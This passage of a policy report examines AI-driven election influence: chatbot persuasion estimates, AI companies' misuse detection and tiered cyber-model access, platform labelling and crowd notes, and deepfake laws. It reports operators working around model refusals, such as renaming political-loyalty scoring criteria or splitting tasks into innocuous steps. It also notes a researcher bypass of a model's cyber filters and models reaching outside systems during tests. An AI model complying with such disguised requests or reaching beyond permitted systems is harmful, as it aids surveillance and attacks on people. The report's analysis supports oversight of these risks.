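People found contact by a chatbot less acceptable, by a little over half a point on a seven-point scale. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future, but they were no less willing to take part in the conversation. Dislike of AI may therefore reduce goodwill towards a campaign without protecting people from persuasion. But participants only read a description, and might react differently to a real message. An operator who hides the use of AI would also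 avoid this loss of goodwill unless someone found out.

### When a small effect could still matter

Suppose 2 percent of voters have a persuasive conversation with an AI, the conversation moves them 3 points towards a candidate on a 100-point scale, and 40 percent of that shift remains on election day. The average shift across all voters is then 0.02 × 3 × 0.4, or 0.024 points. Changing one assumption at a time shows which matter most.

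| Scenario | Voters reached | Shift | Share remaining | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2% | 3 points | 40% | 0.024 points |
| Conversation many months earlier | 2% | 3 points | 14% | 0.008 points |
| Conversation just before the vote | 2% | 3 points | 100% | 0.06 points |
| Most persuasive chatbot estimated | 2% | 15.9 points | 40% | 0.127 points |
| Chatbot that many voters already use | 40% | 3 points | 40% | 0.48 points |

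An ordinary chatbot that reaches 20 times as many people has more effect than one that is five times as persuasive. All the scenarios also assume that nobody argues back.

Converting these figures into votes requires guessing how preferences affect the way people vote. If an average shift of 0.024 points meant that 0.024 percent of voters switched, the starting example would change 24 votes in every 100,000. That would not change the outcome of most elections, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the US presidency, in 2000 by 537 votes out of almost six million, a margin of about 0.009 percent. A tiny effect can decide a race that close, but campaigns can rarely tell in advance which race will be.

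Small electorates are easier to reach. In a local primary with 20,000 voters, a campaign that got a tenth of them into such conversations would move the average by 0.12 points, or about 24 votes on the same assumption. Ballot measures may be even more vulnerable, since the shifts in the Massachusetts experiment were several times larger than those for presidential candidates.

A campaign could also talk only to supporters who might not vote. The petition experiments suggest that AI can get sympathetic people to act, but they did not measure turnout. Someone who takes two minutes to sign a petition during a paid survey may still stay home on election day.

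The last row of the table describes a different kind of risk, political bias in a popular chatbot. About four in ten American adults already use chatbots to search for information, so the company behind a popular one wouldn't need to find an audience. If its chatbot's answers favoured one side, whether deliberately or through an accident of training, the effect could be 20 times that of the starting example. Not all of these users ask about politics, and a factual answer may persuade less than a conversation designed to change someone's mind. But a rival campaign would struggle to counter this bias, because it couldn't see what the chatbot had told each voter.

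## What can AI companies detect, block and disclose?

AI companies look for misuse with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of harm. A classifier can block a request immediately or flag it for later review. Investigators try to work out who is behind a suspicious account and what they are doing. If they find misuse, the company bans the accounts, uses the case to build new detectors and may warn others.

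### From a flag to a ban

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, has a two-stage filter for cyber misuse. SC Media explains that the first stage checks the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A classifier then makes the final decision on anything the first stage flags. Anthropic trained these filters partly on examples of forbidden exchanges and partly on attacks its automated testers generated.

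A flag alone is weak evidence against a user, because attackers are rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 99 percent of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. It would flag about 100 harmless sessions for every malicious one it catches. A company that banned every flagged user would ban mostly innocent people.

When Fable's filters detect a request about hacking, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

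Investigators can't judge risk by how many hacking techniques someone uses either. Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign, the maximum risk score of 100, though it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because its software chained those techniques with little human input. Anthropic is now developing detectors for such long, unattended sequences, which nobody could recognise from a single request.

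The company also learns new signs to look for from each case. The Bangladeshi operator who invented news stories always asked for them in batches of the same size, a habit that can help link a new account to the same operator. Anthropic expected this operator to return after the ban and built detectors based on the operation's behaviour.

### Tips and warnings

Some cases start with a tip from another company. OpenAI told Anthropic about activity on its platform by someone who had returned after earlier misuse. Anthropic then looked for coordinated fake accounts in Kenya and found a marketer ordering political posts in batches of 50. Without the tip, a ban at OpenAI might simply have led the marketer to switch to a competitor.

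All Eyes on Wagner's tip about the Central African Republic prompted Anthropic to begin an internal review, and the researchers' reporting independently confirmed who the people in the network were. An AI company can see what a user asks for, but it may need someone who knows the local media to identify that user.

AI companies also issue warnings. After the French advertising agency's 70 fake newsrooms were discovered, Anthropic published a technical identifier that linked the sites to a single account, along with a sample of their addresses. Other companies can search their own records for these. The September 2026 report includes such details for many of its cases, which partly answers Kevin Beaumont's complaint that the GTG-1002 report had none.

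Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to notify the US government of significant misuse patterns and to share its threat reports before publication. These commitments are voluntary, so the company still decides what counts as significant.

### When the model says no

Models also refuse some requests, but operators can often still get part of what they want. The Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to score radio staff on their political loyalty. Claude flagged the political weighting, so the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring.

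Sometimes the model provides only the harmless part of what a user requests. A Chinese user asked ChatGPT to design a system to monitor "key persons" on social media and collect their posts. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but offered no ideas for collecting it. In another Chinese campaign, ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying but gave the same accounts comments about American electricity prices.

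When an operator tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria, Claude declined several requests for covert interrogation and large-scale fake personas, but it still translated messages and helped profile possible recruits. Refusals work best when a request is plainly harmful by itself. Companies also need to look at the whole account, because refusals work badly when each step looks like translation, office work or ordinary programming.

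### Who gets the strongest models

In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because of its hacking capabilities and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reported that, besides the main partners, about 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software could use it to scan their own systems and open-source code. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in 15 countries to an initial group of roughly 50.

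In June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with the filters in place and gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which has the cyber safeguards lifted.

OpenAI has put more emphasis on checking who the user is. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. Anthropic's system now looks fairly similar, because Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program for vetted organisations.

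| Access in mid-2026 | Who could use it | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The public | General work, with standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Vetted defenders | Finding flaws, analysing malware and testing patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, after stronger checks | Authorised test attacks on live systems |
| Claude Fable 5 | The public | General work; a weaker model answers cyber requests |
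| Claude Opus and Sonnet, with verification | Vetted organisations | Security work with fewer blocks |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Approved partners | Security work with the cyber safeguards lifted |

OpenAI illustrates the difference between its access levels with a flaw that was already public. The ordinary model refuses to write code that exploits the flaw and offers a safer check instead. With Trusted Access, the model writes the code and a vulnerable practice server to run it against, but won't use it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber will use it on a live system, so much of the protection at that level has to come from checking the user and monitoring the account. OpenAI says GPT-5.5-Cyber is meant to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more skilled.

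### The argument for a head start

Restricting a model gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have a similarly powerful tool. Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first two months, according to CyberScoop.

The head start won't last. When Anthropic expanded the programme in June 2026, it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027), possibly without safeguards. Organisations that are slow to install patches also benefit less from the head start.

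Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the period its September report covers, which ends in August. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Fable was publicly available for only about two months of that time, and misuse that Anthropic missed wouldn't appear in the report. The attackers it did catch did serious damage with its less capable models.

### The argument against private gatekeepers

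These programmes let a few companies decide who gets the best defensive tools. Cloud providers and large software makers were early choices for Glasswing, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need the help more. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in who gets access and on what terms.

OpenAI uses objective criteria, such as identity checks, so that defenders of any size can qualify for its cyber defense program (Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes this as the first of its three principles). That is fairer than choosing partners one by one, but OpenAI still writes the criteria, and applicants it rejects cannot appeal to a public authority.

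Governments can also cut off access to models. In June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using either one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including the defenders in Glasswing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

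The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, the bypass gave attackers very little they didn't already have. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, although it says government testers agreed that its safeguards were very strong.

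Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also interrupts ordinary programming more often. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, while other partners, including foreign ones, had to wait. It lifted the order on 30 June.

Part of the problem was the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily other people could find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on how far it goes beyond existing tools. A shared scale might have led to a calmer response, but companies would be helping to write the standard governments use to judge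 their products.

A possible compromise is to give defenders the model's results without access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products in which Mythos works in the background and the customer receives only outputs such as a list of suggested patches, with no way to ask the model for an attack. This could reach many organisations that would never pass the checks for direct access. It does less for researchers who need to explore a problem freely, and everyone who uses these products still depends on a company that can change the terms.

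### What company controls miss

Developers cannot control how people use open-weight models once they are released, so a ban did not stop the Malian surveillance system. Some operators combine these models with commercial ones, so each company sees only part of the work and may find nothing alarming in it.

People whose accounts are banned can open new ones. Anthropic blocks access from Iran and OpenAI blocks access from China, but operators in both countries gained access through services that disguised their location.

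Stolen credentials are harder to deal with because the account belongs to a real customer. Some criminals steal access to sell it. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, which Anthropic labels GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude. It secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole their Anthropic logins, which it sold to other resellers. Requests that misuse such a login may pass through several intermediaries.

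When a company limits access to a model, attackers can target the partners it has approved, so the security of each partner matters. Anthropic says criminals have tried to reach unreleased or limited-access models through AI suppliers, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use stronger login protection, which should help against stolen passwords but not against dishonest approved users.

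How much a ban achieves also depends heavily on its timing. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a tool to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, apparently for a surveillance company called S2T. The tool was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no sign that anyone had used its later stages against real people. The ban on the ShinyHunters extortionists came only after the thefts, when it could prevent further thefts but not recover the stolen records.

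### How much the companies get to read

To detect a long operation, a company has to keep a record of what customers write. In June 2026, Anthropic therefore began storing all requests to its most capable models, and their answers, for at least 30 days. The company says it doesn't train models on this data, logs every time an employee looks at it, and almost always deletes it after 30 days.

The change removed zero data retention, an option that let some business customers have their conversations processed but not stored. Banks, health providers and law firms may not be allowed to let a supplier store some of the information they hold. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that many of them couldn't adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use.

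Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave 30 days as the default in November 2026, with a temporary exemption for eligible businesses, so the headline of that article is overstated. Anthropic is replacing the exemption with a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data on infrastructure they control. The Stack reports that Anthropic's automated tools would run the monitoring there, and that OpenAI had described similar technology a day earlier.

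This could protect a bank's secrets and still detect a suspicious pattern. It is less clear what happens after an alert. Investigators would probably need to read some of the conversations to tell an attack from a security test, and a dishonest customer would have a strong incentive to refuse or delay access.

Ordinary users have less bargaining power. Anthropic says the June change didn't affect its consumer plans, because it already stored those conversations. Its threat reports show how much a company can learn from stored conversations and account records. Anthropic knew what two of the hackers in Changsha studied, where one had interned and which company that person hoped to join. The company also holds similar records on people who have done nothing wrong, including journalists and dissidents who may confide in a chatbot.

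If companies kept conversations only briefly, logged who accessed them and let staff read only flagged ones, they would limit the risk to users' privacy and could still detect misuse. At present, users mostly have to trust what the companies say about how they handle the data.

### Who checks the companies

The main political response in the United States has been a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. As described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

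1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator tests the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

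The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes self-regulation under the accord as Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures. The text leaves room for later laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility.

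The agreement partly covers customer misuse. Monitoring deployed models for cyber risks could include watching for hackers, and an auditor could then test how well the company does it. But the named risks don't include influence operations, and Mascellino mentions no duty to warn victims or publish cases. The passage about hacking came after incidents in which the companies' own models had reached outside systems during tests, which is a different problem from a customer telling a model to attack. Microsoft and the Chinese developers of open-weight models didn't sign.

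Outside testers already check some of the safeguards. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal bypass of Fable 5's filters, meaning one that unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviour. Testers found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic has since promised US government evaluators early access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

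These tests measure only how hard it is for customers to get past the filters, not how well a company finds those who do. Assessors embedded in a company, with access to its internal records, could check whether it spots hackers among its customers, how long it takes to ban them and which cases it leaves out of its threat reports. To do this, they would need to see some of the private conversations that the companies have promised to protect.

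## What do social media platforms do, and does it work?

An AI company can refuse to write a post, but once it exists, limiting its spread is mostly up to social media platforms. They can remove the accounts behind it, recommend it to fewer people, label it or attach a correction. Corbeil and Ferentinos (2026), in *There is No Universal Election Integrity Playbook for Platforms*, argue that the right measures depend on the product, because false claims spread differently through a recommendation-driven video feed than through a private messaging service.

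### Removing accounts and limiting reach

Platforms find coordinated inauthentic behaviour by comparing accounts' technical records and habits. A hundred accounts might register within minutes of each other, log in from the same servers and share the same posts in the same order. One match could be a coincidence, but several suggest a single operator, and the platform can then remove the whole network at once.

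On 14 October 2026, X said it had suspended 13,000 accounts allegedly linked to influence operations from Iran, China and Russia. *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that X gave no breakdown by country. The total shows that X was still looking for networks, but it doesn't show how many X missed.

It missed at least one important account, which posted the false accusation against James Talarico six days later. According to a PolitiFact article reprinted in Ravitch's *Politifact Rates Video Attacking Talarico as a Pedophile to be AI Fake* (2026), the account was created in September, and X listed Romania as the country where it had signed up. X suspended the account late the next day, but by then other accounts were spreading copies of the video, which the suspension didn't remove. Removal works better against a network that takes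 months to build an audience than against a single video that can reach one in a day.

Platforms can also leave a post up but stop recommending it to people who don't follow the author. This is less drastic than removal, but the author may never find out and so may never get the chance to appeal. Meta used to reduce the reach of posts that its American fact-checkers rated false. It has since replaced those fact-checkers with notes written by users, and Meta's *Community Notes* states that a note doesn't limit who can see a post or how widely it can spread.

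### What each platform does, and what has gone

| Platform | AI material | Political ads | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Labels based on metadata and users' own disclosure | Advertisers must disclose realistic AI fakes | User-written notes in the US, fact-checkers elsewhere |
| Google and YouTube | Creators must disclose realistic AI material; YouTube also reads metadata | Advertisers must disclose realistic AI fakes | YouTube limits recommendations and began testing notes in 2024 |
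| TikTok | Labels based on disclosure, metadata, watermarks and detection software | Banned since 2019 | User-written "Footnotes" in the US, launched alongside fact-checking |
| X | Labels in urgent cases on posts that break its election rules | Allowed in the US again since 2023 | User-written Community Notes |

Platforms have removed several safeguards since 2024. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States, and it dropped its limits on recommending political posts. That September, YouTube's owner told Congress that creators banned under old rules on election and Covid falsehoods could return.

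In August 2026, 19 American lawmakers warned that Meta's cuts could leave voters exposed to deepfakes (IANS, *US lawmakers slam Meta's election safeguards*, 2026). Two weeks before the midterms, senior Democrats accused the wider industry of "backsliding" (DiMolfetta, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*, 2026). Meta still removes falsehoods that are likely to interfere directly with political processes or contribute to imminent physical harm.

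### Rules for political ads

Google introduced its disclosure rules for ads in November 2023, and Meta introduced its own in January 2024. When submitting an ad, advertisers must declare AI-made or altered material that shows a real person saying or doing something they didn't, or a realistic event that never happened. Minor edits such as cropping are exempt. The platform then shows a notice with the ad.

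These rules depend heavily on the advertiser's honesty. They also differ between platforms, although campaigns now produce many versions of an ad for different screens. In *The AI Election Ad Surge*, Greenwood (2026) therefore calls for a common baseline.

Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta outlines political ad restrictions* that Meta also planned to restrict campaign ads in the week before the midterms. In earlier elections, it blocked new political ads in the final week but let existing ones keep running. Blocking new ads gives a candidate time to answer a deepfake ad before election day, but it doesn't affect ordinary posts like the Talarico video. Meta also doesn't let users attach notes to ads, so a misleading ad that gets through review runs without corrections from users.

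### How provenance data gets lost

Most labels on AI material rely on provenance data, which is information attached to a file that records how it was made. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. It works as follows:

1. The AI tool creates an image and writes a record naming the tool and stating that AI made the image.
2. The tool calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image, and adds it to the record.
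3. The company signs the record with a secret cryptographic key and stores it in the file as metadata.
4. When someone uploads the file, the platform checks the signature and recalculates the hash. If both match, the platform can label the image.

The signature shows who vouched for the record and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the picture is truthful. A file without a record could be a real photograph or a fake.

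The metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many apps and websites remove it when they compress an upload. An invisible watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the picture. Google's SynthID, for example, slightly changes the colours of pixels in a pattern that people can't see but Google's software can detect. The pattern usually survives compression and cropping, though heavy editing can destroy it. Other platforms can read the pattern only if they have access to a suitable detector.

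Platforms can fail to label AI-made images even when the metadata survives. Meta's image generator marks its pictures with an older kind of metadata maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC). IPTC reports that Instagram recognised some of these pictures as AI-made, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Andy Parsons, who works on C2PA at Adobe, told Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users.

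A propagandist can avoid the system by using an open-weight model that adds no marks. Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind the Talarico video, has little reason to use a tool that marks its output.

### How often platforms label AI material

Indicator has tested the system twice by uploading its own AI-generated images and videos. In October 2025 it published 516 posts on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but no others. Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own generators.

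For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 files with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Share of AI files labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved. Whether a file was labelled depended on the tool that made it, the device used to upload it and the platform. OpenAI's files were labelled most often, and LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all of them. The samples are small, but they probably overstate how well the platforms label AI-generated files, because the files came from large companies that have promised to mark their output. Material from people trying to deceive would be harder to detect.

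By July 2026 TikTok had put AI labels on more than 3 billion videos, according to *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, a guide by the marketing company Billo. Nobody can calculate a success rate from that without knowing how many AI videos TikTok carried. Users who want to check a file themselves also have little help. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detection tools from 13 AI companies, found them at six, and fooled all but one of the tools.

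### What labels do to belief

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people less likely to believe a headline or want to share it, whether the headline was true or false. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. An AI label is therefore a fairly weak warning about false content, and it also makes honest users somewhat less credible.

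Labeling a message as AI-generated may do little to make its argument less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policy. The messages shifted opinions by nearly 10 points on average. Telling readers that AI had written them made no significant difference to that shift, although most readers believed the label.

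Partial labelling creates another problem, because people may take a missing label as a sign that something is genuine. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Implied Truth Effect* with more than 5,000 Americans. Participants who saw fact-check warnings on some false headlines found the other false headlines more believable than participants who saw no warnings did. In a follow-up study on sharing, the effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified.

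Those were fact-check warnings, so the effect may differ in size for AI labels. But the danger seems real on a platform that labels one in seven AI images, because users who are used to the label may trust the unlabeled ones more than they should.

### How crowd-written notes work

On X, volunteers write short corrections and other volunteers rate them. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp win, so X uses a formula that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. In simplified form, it treats each rating as a sum:

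rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates viewpoints from past ratings, giving the two camps opposite signs. If only one camp likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for its high ratings and its helpfulness score stays low. If both camps like it, the viewpoint term can't explain the high ratings, so the score rises and X displays the note. Meta's system also requires agreement between people who have disagreed before.

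This makes the system harder for a crowd of partisans to capture, but it also keeps accurate notes hidden when one side won't accept them. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2025) argues that this makes the system poorly suited to polarising subjects. Data from X support this. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 8.9 percent of the notes written by people, but only 5.7 percent of those about politics.

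AI is starting to help with Community Notes. X now lets developers enrol AI note writers, and it displayed 18 percent of their notes overall and 15.8 percent of their political notes. The AI writers may have picked easier targets, so these rates don't prove that they write better notes than people do. They also relied heavily on news agencies and fact-checking sites such as Reuters, Snopes and PolitiFact. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found that notes cite professional fact-checkers far more often than earlier research had suggested, so a platform that stops paying fact-checkers may still depend on their work.

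Readers seem to value the explanations. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,810 Americans in which people on both sides of politics trusted notes more than unexplained warnings that a post was misleading. Notes also helped participants spot misleading posts.

Coverage is much weaker on Meta's platforms. In September 2026 Indicator looked for notes on posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked. It found them on 20.5 percent of the posts on X and 3 percent of those on Instagram. Meta replied that its programme is newer and labels twice as many posts a day as its American fact-checkers did. Indicator's finding and Meta's reply can both be true if volunteers mostly correct different posts than fact-checkers do, such as harmless AI pictures instead of false claims about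 voting.

*Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation* (Mündges, 2026) reports that Meta displayed 900 notes in the first six months of its Community Notes programme in the United States, while it put fact-checking labels on about 35 million Facebook posts in the EU over a similar period. These counts overstate the difference, because one fact-check can produce labels on many copies of the same claim.

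Meta's old fact-checking program also had large gaps. Shortly before the program ended in the United States, Dimitriadis, Maitland and Sadeghi looked for posts spreading 30 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, and found that Meta had marked only 14 percent of those posts as false (*Before Shutdown, Meta's Fact-Checking Program Only Labeled 14 Percent*, 2025). *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies and concludes that neither approach performs strongly on trust, scale and impact together. Using both would make more sense than replacing one with the other.

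### Why notes arrive too late

Among the notes R Street examined that got a verdict, the median time from submission to verdict was about six hours. Measured from the original post, the median delay was more than 15 hours, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD, 2025). During Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, only 10 percent of the widely shared falsehoods ISD sampled ever got a visible note, and those notes took 46 hours on average.

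Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated how much this delay reduces the effect of notes on X. Once a note appeared, it cut further reposts by about 46 percent, but the reduction over the whole life of the post was less than 12 percent. These figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the reposts had already happened before the note appeared.

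The Talarico video followed much the same pattern. Accounts with large followings began posting it after about 12 hours, so a note with the typical 15-hour delay would have come about three hours too late. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, has asked Meta for a fast track. If a post makes a serious accusation during voting, a platform could also stop recommending it for a few hours while someone checks the claim, without deleting the post.

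### The free-expression objection

Critics of removal argue that a private company shouldn't decide what voters may read. Moderators make mistakes, governments can pressure them, and a deleted post can't be debated. Meta defends its switch to notes on similar grounds, saying it doesn't want to be an arbiter of truth.

This objection is strong against deleting opinions or disputed claims, but weaker against removing fake networks. A platform can show that one person runs 200 accounts without judging anything those accounts say. The Talarico account also impersonated a real man, who had his own interest in getting it taken down. Fact-checkers also say they never had the power critics describe. In Reaction's *I worked as a Meta fact-checker*, a former member of Meta's programme recalls being able to flag posts as false or altered, and describes fact-checkers as one voice among many.

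Platforms that judge accounts by their behaviour can mistake activists who coordinate their posts, or dissidents who hide their names and locations, for an influence operation. A platform that suspends 13,000 accounts will probably suspend some by mistake. Appeals would help those users, and publishing samples of the removed posts would let outsiders judge the platform's decisions. Twitter, now X, used to release archives of removed posts.

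### What outsiders can no longer measure

Independent researchers have lost much of their access to platform data. In 2023 X ended the free access that academics had relied on and began charging prices most of them couldn't afford. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to approved researchers, which shuts out most newsrooms.

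Much of the research on crowd-written notes covers X because X publishes its notes and ratings. Meta and TikTok share far less, according to Indicator. Three months after Meta launched its notes, Indicator had to ask three users for screenshots, which yielded 61 posts. Nobody outside Meta can calculate how long its notes take to appear or how many accurate ones never do.

Because of the same lack of data, auditors test labels by uploading their own files. These tests show how a platform treats a test image, but not what share of real political deepfakes goes unlabelled. Researchers also can't see who was recommended a post, how many of its viewers live in a particular state, or whether people who saw a correction had already seen the false claim. X may hold records that would show roughly how many Texans watched the Talarico video before they voted.

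Platforms have a legitimate reason for some of these limits, since detailed records of what people read can reveal their politics. Audience totals by region and hour would reveal much less about any individual but still show whether most people saw the content before or after the platform labeled it or suspended the account.

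## What do laws say about political deepfakes and covert campaigns?

Laws on political deepfakes and covert campaigns mainly require labels on AI material or political ads, ban deceptive fakes near elections, or make platforms assess and reduce risks.

| Law | Who must comply | What triggers the duty | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Makers of AI tools, and organisations or professionals who use them | Generating AI content or publishing a deepfake | Mainly national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
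| EU political advertising regulation | Sponsors, ad firms and publishers | Placing a political ad | National authorities | 6% of annual income, budget or turnover |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and users | Generating or posting AI content | The internet regulator and other agencies | Set by other laws |
| Texas Election Code | Anyone who makes a deepfake video and gets it published | Intent to deceive, within 30 days of an election | Prosecutors | A year in jail and a $4,000 fine |
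| California's AB 2839 (struck down) | Almost anyone who spreads deceptive election media | A fake likely to harm a candidate or confidence in the result | Courts, if someone sues | Damages and court orders |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Yearly risk assessment | European Commission | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act | Platforms and search engines with British users | Risk of illegal content | Ofcom, the communications regulator | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |

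### Rules that require a label

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides the duty to disclose AI-generated content between the company that makes an AI tool and whoever uses it. The company must mark the tool's output in a form software can read. An organisation or professional that publishes a deepfake must tell viewers that it is artificial no later than when they first see it. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Obvious satire needs only a notice that doesn't spoil the work, and people using AI for purely personal purposes are exempt.

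IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the duty to label deepfakes. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that makers of tools already on the market by then got until 2 December to mark their tools' output. That deadline has only just passed, so it is too early to judge whether the marks work. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says that content published before the rules applied does not have to be labelled.

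The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies practical steps for complying. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the code appeared on 10 June and has since received a formal finding of adequacy. Companies therefore had less than eight weeks between the final code and the first deadline. The Commission's guidelines on the same duties were still a draft in late June, according to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026).

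A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. Each ad needs a notice stating the sponsor, the amount paid and the election it concerns. The notice must also disclose whether AI helped choose who would see the ad, but it doesn't have to disclose whether AI made the pictures. Sponsors from outside the EU can't buy ads in the three months before a vote. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply, citing the burden and legal uncertainty, but campaigns can still post the same videos on their platforms for free.

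China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover more stages between a file's creation and its posting than Article 50 does. AI services must add hidden metadata and, in many cases, a visible label. Users must declare AI material when they post it. Platforms must check for the metadata, and if it is missing but they detect other signs of AI, they must label the post as suspected AI. These checks fill a gap in Article 50, which doesn't require platforms to read the marks that toolmakers add. But China also has state censorship and real-name registration, which make traceable files useful for finding whoever made an unwelcome video. The rules apply to services offered to the public in China and don't restrain covert Chinese campaigns on Western platforms.

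### Bans near elections

Dale reports that roughly half of American states have a law on campaign deepfakes and that many of these laws only require disclosure. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Democrats in New York asked election officials to investigate an AI ad by a Republican campaign for governor because it allegedly lacked the required disclosure.

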